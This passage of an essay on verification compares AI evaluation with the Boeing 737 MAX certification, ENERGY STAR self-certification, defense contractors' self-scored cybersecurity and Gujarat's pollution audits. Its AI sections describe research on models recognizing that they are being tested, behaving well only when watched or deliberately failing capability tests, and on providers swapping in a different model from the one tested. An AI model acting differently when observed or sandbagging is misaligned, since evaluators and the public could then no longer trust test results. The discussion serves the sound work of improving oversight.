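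The main result is each model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen real interaction, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model tested had the highest AUROC, so the models that have since replaced them may well be better at distinguishing evaluations from real interactions.

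An earlier benchmark, by Needham and colleagues (2025), used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the best AUROC on it was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which the model acted as an agent. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 does not measure a year's progress.

These scores also depend on details of the method. Using one fixed set of questions for all models lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. The models were also more likely to judge a real interaction to be genuine if it involved a Claude model. The identity of the model in the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have explained none. Some apparent test recognition may therefore be a response to writing style.

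*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal activity instead of asking them questions. It trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to separate evaluation prompts from prompts in real use. In all six models studied, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7. The models therefore contained the information needed to distinguish the two, but a probe can find information that a model never uses.

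Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is less evidence of that. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognize tests when asked. They cite Apollo Research, which observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in some tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic, which found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it.

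The strongest evidence that models' awareness of being tested affects their behavior comes from experiments that manipulate that awareness. Three groups cited by Li and colleagues strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with it, and the models' behavior on safety-relevant tasks changed. These experiments show that the signals can affect behavior, but not how often a model behaves well in an ordinary safety test only because it has recognized the test.

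A model that believes it is in a simulation may instead behave worse than it would in real use, because it expects no consequences. It may also deliberately fail a test of its abilities. Evaluation awareness therefore makes a test result less certain without showing which way to correct it.

Unlike a defeat device, which switches at a definite point, models often misclassify real use as a test. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the average score for real interactions ranged from 0.41 to 0.60 across model families. A model that behaves well whenever it classifies an interaction as a test would then also behave well in much of its real use. This is little reassurance if the interactions it classifies as real are the ones where it could do the most damage.

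### Which of these gaps attestation can close

Attestation can deal with substitution much better than with a model that recognizes tests.

| Gap between test and use | What attestation can prove | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases a different version from the one tested | Whether the two models have the same hash | How the tested model behaves in use |
| The provider sends some requests to a cheaper model | Which model produced each response that carries a proof | Which model produced the rest |
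| The model recognizes the test | That the same model ran in both settings | Whether it behaved the same way in both |

An attested evaluation, in which the hardware signs a test score together with the model's hash, would have shown that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. Quantization also changes the hash, even when the versions' outputs are so similar that classifiers cannot tell them apart. The provider has to attach a proof to every response, because a provider that proves its model's identity only during audits can still serve a substitute to everyone else. The attestation should also cover the provider's instructions and settings, since these can change a model's behavior without changing its weights.

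A hash cannot make test conditions representative, but the signed statement can identify the exact questions in a test, which helps a reader judge how closely they resemble real use. Even if the questions are secret, a model may recognize from their style that they are a test.

Testing models on material from real use is the nearest equivalent to driving the cars on the road. In one method, researchers at OpenAI take a real conversation, remove the original model's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. This makes the test more realistic, but Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even when they replaced the last nine messages.

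The West Virginia researchers could drive a car wherever they liked, and its manufacturer had no way to know. But an auditor of an AI service usually has to send every question to the company's servers, where the company can see which account it came from. To reproduce the road test, an auditor would need accounts that the company cannot distinguish from those of ordinary customers, or a random sample of real conversations that the company did not select.

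## Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly a new airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to find that the design meets federal safety standards. American law lets the agency delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees. Volkswagen had to satisfy a separate agency with its own laboratory, but Boeing employees both produced and judged the evidence of compliance for large parts of the 737 MAX. The FAA certified the airplane in March 2017. Two of the airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly forced their noses down. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

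### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

Much of what outsiders know about the certification comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report draws heavily on Boeing's internal documents, and many of its findings match those of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities (listed in Bellamy, 2019).

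In certification, the manufacturer must show that a design complies with the standards, and the FAA must find that it does. Under a program the FAA set up in 2005, Boeing appointed about 1,500 of its employees as authorized representatives, who could make these findings for the agency. Boeing continued to pay and supervise them.

In remote attestation terms, Boeing's design engineers were the Attester, and the safety standards served as the Reference Values. The authorized representatives acted as the Verifier on delegated items. The FAA relied on their findings when it issued the certificate, and airlines and passengers relied on the certificate.

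Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers as its designees, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The new program put Boeing managers and advisers between the engineers and the FAA, partly so that FAA engineers would receive fewer inquiries. The Technical Review found that this prevented "free communication of issues/concerns to the FAA". A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

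The FAA intended to delegate the review of well-understood, low-risk designs to Boeing and have its own engineers review new or safety-critical ones. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX, or 32%. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA initially kept the review of the safety documents for the software that later contributed to both crashes, but then delegated that as well.

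### MCAS, from first design to the crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they caused its nose to pitch up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew that manufacturers have to test but passenger flights would not normally make. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS took its input from one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

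Boeing concluded in its hazard assessments that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, the result could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken longer than that in a simulator in 2012. Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds, and Boeing continued to assume that they would respond in time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of the four authorized representatives who knew about the simulator result told the FAA.

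In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to outsiders. According to the minutes, they were concerned that if they presented it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with their decision to use the name MCAS only inside the company and describe the software externally as an addition to the existing speed trim system.

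In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more authority to move the stabilizer at low speed, to meet requirements for how the airplane behaves near a stall. The software had worked only between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound). It could now activate from about Mach 0.2, a range that includes the speeds around takeoff and landing. Hours after managers approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions.

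What the FAA knew about the redesign depended on the office:

| FAA office | Its part in the certification | Did it know of the redesign before the first crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Certification Office | Its test pilots checked how the airplane handled | Yes, because the redesign affected their test flights |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | It oversaw Boeing's representatives and had delegated the MCAS work to them | No |
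| Aircraft Evaluation Group | It decided how much training pilots needed, and agreed to the change in the manual | No |

The Technical Review concluded that information about MCAS was so fragmented, and reached such disconnected groups, that the FAA had difficulty recognizing its implications. According to FlightGlobal, the panel thought this new use of the stabilizer should have prompted a special FAA analysis. The panel believed the analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

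On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 reported a false angle. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the airplane hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The same airplane had the same fault on its flight the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut electric power to the stabilizer. On March 10, 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

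### Concealment

The most direct evidence that Boeing deceived the FAA is the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021, in which the company admitted to a conspiracy to defraud the agency's Aircraft Evaluation Group. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a few hours of training on a computer or tablet. Simulator training would have made the airplane less attractive to airlines and, by Boeing's estimate, cost the company $243.6 million.

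In 2015, Boeing told the group that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn. The group provisionally approved computer-based training in August 2016, unaware that MCAS could now activate at low speed. Three months later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed the low-speed activation in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither of them corrected the mistake, and a week later the chief pilot proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the group's draft report.

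The agreement establishes Boeing's legal responsibility but not the guilt of its chief technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted of fraud in 2022. The Department of Justice concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Other Boeing employees had disclosed the wider speed range to the FAA staff who assessed airworthiness.

Ending delegation would not have prevented Boeing's technical pilots from misleading the FAA, because the FAA made the training decision itself and the pilots belonged to a different group from the one that supplied information on airworthiness. An independent Verifier can still reach the wrong verdict if it depends on the Attester for its facts, as happened with Volkswagen's undisclosed software.

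The 2013 minutes suggest that others at Boeing, besides the two pilots, wanted to keep attention away from MCAS. Boeing has pointed out that the employees decided to retain the software's name, and the House committee concedes that describing MCAS as an extension of speed trim was technically accurate. Boeing also gave the FAA some documents that described MCAS as new. The minutes are good evidence of the motive for calling MCAS an extension of speed trim, but weaker evidence of an organized effort to hide the software from the agency.

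### An assessment that no longer matched the design

The second explanation does not require anyone to have lied. Boeing did not update the affected certification plans after the redesign. In December 2018, it acknowledged to the FAA that it had run several tests only on the earlier version of MCAS. The FAA began its first detailed analysis of the software in January 2019, after the first crash. A draft of that analysis found that an independent reviewer reading only Boeing's safety assessment could not have evaluated it effectively or understood how the whole system worked.

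An outdated assessment best explains how the more dangerous version of MCAS got through certification. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign and failed to tell their colleagues, which would be odd if concealment by Boeing were the main cause. But the outdated assessment doesn't explain everything, because Boeing had evidence of slow pilot reactions four years before it changed the design.

Boeing's technical pilots understood that the provisional training decision assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane", but the FAA depended on Boeing to report any such change. The 737 MAX's certification had no mechanism to suspend an approval when the design it covered changed. Remote attestation is much stricter about changes. For example, iPhones reject any Apple server running unlisted software.

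### Pressure on the representatives

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, and more than 520 responded. Of these, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. In response to another question, 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting pressure. When members of Congress asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive emphasized that 97% understood how to report pressure, a figure that does not measure how many had felt it.

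Only about a third of the representatives responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Even if nobody else felt pressure, the survey would still imply that about 14% of all representatives, or roughly 200 people, did. Their comments mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both an FAA representative and a Boeing expert, so the figure includes more than pressure from managers to give a particular answer.

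AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that outside reviewers in the Technical Review also cited "undue pressures" on Boeing's representatives. Before a 2015 settlement with the company, FAA investigations had already found that some employees who were supposed to represent the agency had represented Boeing instead.

None of this shows that a representative approved MCAS against their own judgment. Some representatives raised concerns inside Boeing about problems that later contributed to the crashes. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the airplane, a representative asked how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". The House Committee on Transportation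 and Infrastructure found that the representatives had not taken either concern to the FAA.

The committee documented four cases in which representatives failed to tell the FAA something important. Three concerned the simulator result, the repeated activations, and the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. In the fourth, a representative knew that Boeing was delivering airplanes with a broken alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Not all of these omissions broke FAA rules, because representatives had no general duty to report their concerns.

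An FAA engineer who heard no objections might reasonably have been reassured, but how much depends on how often a worried representative would have spoken up. If 90% of worried representatives would have contacted the FAA, silence is 10 times as likely when a representative has no serious concern as when they have one (1 / 0.1). If only 10% would have done so, silence is about 1.1 times as likely (1 / 0.9), which makes it almost useless as evidence that the representative had no serious concern. The committee was looking for failures, so its four cases can't be used to estimate the true rate, but they suggest that the FAA should not have relied on silence.

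### The case for delegation

The FAA could not have done this work alone. According to the Technical Review, its Boeing oversight office had 45 employees to cover five airliner programs. Twenty-four of the employees were engineers, and only six of those engineers were senior. Aviation authorities around the world delegate because they also have too few staff, and because the engineers who build a complex system usually understand it best. The MCAS case supports the second reason, because a representative with access to Boeing's tests identified the danger of repeated activation more than two years before the first crash.

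Supporters can also point to aviation's safety record. The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, cited this record after the MAX crashes.

The safety record of American airlines is good evidence that delegation is compatible with very safe flying. It is weaker evidence for the program under which Boeing certified the MAX, which the FAA fully implemented only around 2009. Many of the airplanes in that record were older designs, and their safety also depended on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. The record excludes crashes of FAA-certified airplanes flown by foreign carriers, such as the Lion Air crash in 2018. In 2013, the FAA grounded the 787, a Boeing airliner certified under the same program as the MAX,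 after battery fires.

Moving all certification work to the FAA would not remove commercial pressure either. In a 2019–2020 survey of the agency's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, but the House committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts, including on lightning protection for the 787.

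### The 2020 reform

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve new representatives and makes it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can operate safety-critical functions without a pilot's command, as MCAS did. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. These rules address several of the failures on the MAX, but most of the expertise remains with manufacturers.

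The act also required an expert panel to review manufacturers that hold delegated authority. In February 2024, the panel found that a reorganization at Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with representatives, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. In May 2024, the Department of Justice determined that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to maintain an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. That finding concerned compliance across the company, so it is weak evidence of whether representatives had become more independent.

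### Safety teams inside AI companies

Safety researchers at an AI company are in a similar position to Boeing's representatives. They know the system well and have access that outsiders lack, but they test a product that their employer wants to release. They have less formal protection in one respect, because they usually work only for the company, while Boeing's representatives had a legal role on behalf of a regulator.

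Their assessments can also become outdated quickly. A company might test a model that only answers questions, then let it run code or send payments without changing its weights or their hash. An assessment would need to specify the tools, permissions and instructions it covers, and the company would have to repeat the relevant tests when any of these changed.

In October 2026, OpenAI had a dispute over how freely such researchers may speak to an outside evaluator. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

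The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that has also investigated an incident at OpenAI. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

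Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right, and both may be partly right. Researchers could break a genuine confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator information it needed. AI companies have legitimate secrets, such as security weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and an evaluator does not need every document. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may become more cautious about what they tell METR. If they do, an evaluator should be less reassured when they raise no concerns.

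A company and an evaluator could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what employees may discuss without a manager's permission. The evaluator could publish those terms with its results so that readers know which subjects employees were not free to discuss.

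## Self-certification under ENERGY STAR and in US defence contracts

The agencies that dealt with Volkswagen and Boeing examined at least part of the companies' evidence, but some government programs examine almost none. ENERGY STAR, the American label for energy-efficient products, long accepted most manufacturers' figures without checking them. The Department of Defense lets many contractors score their own cybersecurity, though a contractor that reports a false score risks a fraud suit.

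### Twenty invented products

EPA introduced ENERGY STAR in 1992 and later ran it jointly with the Department of Energy. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 product models. The label was worth money to manufacturers because federal agencies had to buy products with it or a similar federal designation, and states were preparing to spend nearly $300 million on rebates for labeled appliances.

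In most product categories, a manufacturer entered its efficiency figures on a form and certified that the product met the standard. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes an undercover test of this process by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. The investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a cell phone. All four became ENERGY STAR partners within two weeks and could download the label before they had an approved product.

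The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist. Officials approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. One of the 15 was an 18-inch-high alarm clock that ran on gasoline, which the investigators described as "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". They had entered it in an automated system that flagged only unusual figures, and EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description.

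Human review did not always catch false claims. The invented dehumidifier's stated efficiency was 20% higher than that of any similar product on the list, so an official emailed the company to ask whether the figure was right. The company confirmed it, and the official approved the product.

| Type of check | Approved | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third party required | 14 | 0 | 2 |
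| Third party required, and officials enforced this | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third party required, but officials accepted the company's word | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third party required, outcome unknown | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both rejections came from outside verification. The investigators claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute had tested a ventilating fan, but officials checked with the institute and learned that it had not. Another product, an air cleaner, was pictured on the company's website as a space heater with a feather duster attached. The form required a file number from a safety laboratory, which the investigators left blank. Officials asked the company about it, and approved the product after the company replied that it met the standard.

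### What the label was worth as evidence

If 98% of efficient products and 75% of inefficient ones could get the ENERGY STAR label, seeing it would raise a shopper's confidence that a product was efficient from 70% to only about 75%.

But invented applicants are not a sample of real ones. The investigators chose their products partly to probe particular controls, and their companies had no customers or reputation to lose. The test shows how easily false figures got through, but not how often real manufacturers submitted them. The shopper needs to know both:

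P(label given inefficient) = P(false application given inefficient) × P(approval given false application)

If only one in ten makers of inefficient products would submit false figures, 7.5% of such products would get the label, and the label would raise the shopper's confidence to about 97%. The label may therefore have been quite good evidence in 2010, but if so, most of its value came from manufacturers' unwillingness to submit false figures. GAO described the program as "relying on corporate honesty and industry self-policing".

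Manufacturers had some reason for restraint in their claims, since competitors sometimes tested their products. Complaints from competitors led to a dispute over how LG had tested certain refrigerators, and the Department of Energy ordered the company to remove the label from some of them by January 2010. That month the department also settled with Haier over four freezer models that might have used more energy than reported. Haier attributed this to a possible defect in a part, so its figures may have been wrong without anyone lying. These cases show that products did not always match their labels, but not how many other mismatches went unnoticed. EPA tested some products already on sale, but only in high-volume categories, and GAO did not examine how well those tests worked.

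Officials also told GAO that the forms deterred fraud by warning that false statements to the government are a crime. Some forms omitted the warning, and where it appeared it cited the wrong title of the US Code. This typing error would probably not protect someone who lied from conviction, but it suggests that few people had read the warning closely.

EPA had already planned in December 2009 to have independent laboratories test products in most categories before approval. After GAO's report, the program revised its certification process and enforcement, according to Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*. The undercover test supports requiring independent testing, provided that laboratories send their results directly to officials. One of the three undecided applications included results that the investigators had made up and attributed to an accredited laboratory.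 Independent testing also doesn't solve the problem that Volkswagen posed, because manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests, as *Consumer Reports* and officials from the Department of Energy's inspector general had found.

### How defense contractors score themselves

Many defense contractors hold sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical data about a weapon. Their contracts require them to protect it with the security controls in SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication. Each contractor scores its own implementation of the controls and enters the result in a Department of Defense database. A perfect score is 110. Each missing control lowers the score, by more if the control is more important, and the lowest possible score is −203.

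The False Claims Act penalizes defence contractors that lie about their security controls. An invoice to the government is a claim for payment. If the contract requires certain controls and the contractor knows it doesn't have them, the government can treat the invoice as false or fraudulent and sue.

Private citizens can bring such a suit too. According to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents them, someone who knows of fraud can file a sealed complaint on the government's behalf and receive 15% to 30% of whatever the government recovers. An employee who knows that a score is false therefore has a financial reason to report it, although doing so may end their career.

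### MORSECORP

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company later admitted that it reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021 and left it in the database for almost a year after a consultant told it in July 2022 that the score was actually −142. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* reports that the consultant found the company had implemented only 22% of the controls.

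| Date | Score | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 104 | MORSECORP |
| July 2022 | −142 | A consultant, who reported it to MORSECORP |
| June 2023 | 57 | A third party |
| October 2023 | 82 | A third party |
| May 2024 | 110 | A third party |

The last three scores come from the company's settlement agreement with the Department of Justice (2025). They suggest that the company could have complied fully.

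No one outside MORSECORP read the consultant's report, so it did not expose the false score. The case began in January 2023, when the company's head of security filed a complaint, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. The government served a subpoena about two months later, and the company corrected its score three months after that. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5%.

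The consultant measured the network 18 months after the company scored itself, so the 246-point gap is not an exact measure of the original error. But MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. In the listed facts, it did not admit that anyone knew in January 2021 that the score of 104 was wrong. The evidence that the company knew is much stronger from July 2022, when it had the consultant's finding and did not pass it on. A spokesperson told Raywood, a journalist at SC Media UK, that the settlement concerned "historic" allegations and that the company now complied with all requirements.

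One case cannot show how inaccurate other contractors' scores are, especially a case that came to light because the score was so wrong. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports on surveys of defense contractors by two security companies, Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Contractors were more confident that they complied but less able to prove it. That is a reason to doubt self-scores in general, though both companies sell services to contractors that need to comply, and surveys are weaker evidence than network inspections.

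### When a false claim pays

Suppose a contractor gains G from a false claim, and that with probability p somebody detects it and the contractor pays a penalty F. On average, the false claim earns

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − p × F

so it does not pay when

G < p × F

or, equivalently, when the chance of detection is greater than G / F. This assumes that the contractor cares only about money and keeps the gain even if it is caught. If it would also lose the gain, deterrence is easier.

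G is how much more the contractor gains by lying than by taking its best honest alternative. MORSECORP's whistleblower alleged that false statements had won it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, but only part of that revenue would have been profit, and a company that could have met the standard gained only the cost it avoided. A hypothetical contractor would face a penalty of $4.6 million if caught. If it could have complied for $500,000, lying becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds 11%. If it could not have complied in time and would have lost $3 million in profit, the chance has to exceed 65%. If the lost profit were $5 million, lying would be profitable even if detection were certain.

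Legislators can raise the penalty to make up for a low chance of detection, but only to a point. With a 2% chance, the penalty has to be more than 50 times the gain, or $25 million for the contractor that saved $500,000. A contractor with assets of $5 million can lose only that much, so the chance of detection has to be above 10% to deter it, however large the legal penalty, unless its managers are personally at risk. Delay weakens deterrence further. MORSECORP, for example, paid four years after it reported its score of 104.

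The same penalty can therefore make a signed claim worth a great deal or almost nothing. Suppose the gains available to non-compliant firms are spread evenly between zero and $5 million, the penalty is $4.6 million, and 98% of compliant firms sign. A non-compliant firm signs if it expects to profit:

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Non-compliant firms that sign | Belief in compliance, starting from 70% |
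|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.23 million | 95% | 71% |
| 25% | $1.15 million | 77% | 75% |
| 50% | $2.3 million | 54% | 81% |
| 90% | $4.14 million | 17% | 93% |

At a 5% chance of detection, the threat of a multimillion-dollar penalty changes the reader's confidence in the claim by one percentage point. Real firms are less calculating than this assumes. Some would not lie however much they stood to gain, and others sign a false claim because they believe it. Liability can prevent some of these mistaken claims if it makes firms check before they sign.

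How much weight liability adds to a claim therefore depends on who could find out that the claim is false. In MORSECORP's case, the head of security could. Settlements don't show how often false scores are detected, because undetected ones never lead to a settlement. For some claims about AI systems, the chance of detection may be close to zero. If an operator signs a statement that its agents' receipts are complete, but an omitted action left no record outside the company and no employee noticed it, even an enormous penalty gives the statement no extra weight.

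### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no money or effort and has no direct consequences for the sender. Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want the same thing. A contractor that asks an agency not to send it sensitive files yet, because its network isn't ready, has little reason to lie. But when every contractor wants the contract and a high score helps to win it, contractors will report a high score whether or not they are ready, so the agency learns nothing from the score.

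A costly signal is informative because it costs more to send when it is false. If sending it brings a benefit B, it separates honest firms from dishonest ones when

cost if true < B < cost if false

For a contractor, the benefit of submitting a false score is the gain from the false claim, and the cost is the expected penalty, p × F. An honest contractor pays only for the time it takes to work out its score. The False Claims Act can thus turn cheap talk into a costly signal without changing what the contractor submits. The ENERGY STAR application was closer to cheap talk because officials rarely checked the figures, despite the penalty threatened on the forms.

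A certificate is not informative just because it is expensive. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports a Small Business Administration estimate that certification by an outside assessor can cost a small defense contractor about $593,800. If assessors passed everyone who paid, the certificate would show only that a firm could afford it. A high price can even make the system less informative, because an honest firm that expects $400,000 in profit from defense work would not pay $593,800 to keep that work. A small firm's lack of a certificate would then be weak evidence about its security.

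### The suspended move to outside assessors

The Department of Defense had planned to rely less on contractors' own statements. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks whether contractors meet the security requirements in their contracts. The first phase began on November 10, 2025, and consisted mainly of self-assessments. The Department of War (2025) reminded contractors that they had to submit a formal affirmation with these. Under the plan, contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information would start to need assessments by outside organizations a year after the first phase began.

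On July 13, 2026, the department suspended this second phase. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) states that compliance costs were forcing innovative companies out of defense work. The self-assessments and the duty to protect the data remain. During the suspension, the department will enforce the NIST standard through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

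The suspension makes the department rely more on liability, while the chance of detection depends mostly on insiders and occasional government checks. In a questionnaire reproduced in FutureFeed's *DOW CMMC RFI Response Builder*, the department asks contractors how it can use self-attestation "to maintain trust while reducing cost and administration". *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses and that over half favored the pause. Outside assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors were following federal policies. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said officials still had to resolve this.

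Davies also argues that an assessment describes a contractor's security on one day, while threats change constantly. This is fair, and MORSECORP's third-party score nearly doubled in 11 months. But a self-assessment also describes only one day, and the company's original score stayed in the database for more than two years. Frequent automated checks would address this better than removing the outside assessor.

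The price of outside assessments may not be the main obstacle for small firms, which would weaken the case for the pause. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarizes reporting by Federal News Network, says that some respondents objected to that price, but many pointed to the cost of software, specialized systems and documentation, or were unsure which information they had to protect. Honest contractors still have to pay for the controls during the suspension, so the pause saves the most money for contractors that falsely claim to have them.

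In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, also opposes loosening the standard. In October 2026 the department's task force set out short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The options include clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower version of the second phase. Hive Systems noted at the end of October that the department had approved none of them.

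### The secure-software attestation form

The government has also retreated from a much broader self-attestation requirement. In September 2022, after several serious cyberattacks, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to use certain software only if its producer attested to following secure development practices. The White House approved a standard form for this in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

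The producer's claim describes its own development process, which an agency that buys the finished program usually can't observe. A later security flaw is weak evidence that the producer lied, because careful companies also ship flawed software. The producer's own engineers are best placed to detect a false statement, as at MORSECORP.

On January 23, 2026, OMB withdrew the general requirement. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also said the rules kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and did not account for the danger of insecure hardware.

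Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disagrees about the burden. He writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that a company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the underlying NIST framework and produce records of this in its normal work. His group's main concern was that the form covered only some of the framework's practices. Although Lipner speaks for an industry group, his argument is good evidence that the form added little work for careful companies. It doesn't show how many careless companies also signed.

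Agencies may still use the form, but no longer have to. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects the lack of a standard process to create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government. The change could help agencies if they replace the signature with something harder to fake, such as an outside test of the software they plan to buy. An agency that drops the form without replacing it will avoid some paperwork, but won't know any more about how the software was made.

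## Auditors paid by the firms they audit in Gujarat

Under the Department of Defense's suspended plan, contractors would have paid outside organizations to assess their security. The Indian state of Gujarat has used a similar arrangement for industrial pollution since 1996. Highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm, but each plant chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested whether auditors would become more honest if plants no longer chose or paid them.

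### What auditors reported under the usual system

An auditor visits a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler exhaust, and sends the readings to the plant and the state regulator. The auditor is therefore the Verifier, and the regulator is the Relying Party.

The system had formal safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But audit prices suggested that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees.

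To check the auditors' readings, the researchers had engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same points in the plants, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. The colleges found that 56% of readings were within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported 85%. The auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Pollution varies from week to week, so some disagreement was inevitable, but random variation would have made the auditors' readings too high about as often as too low.

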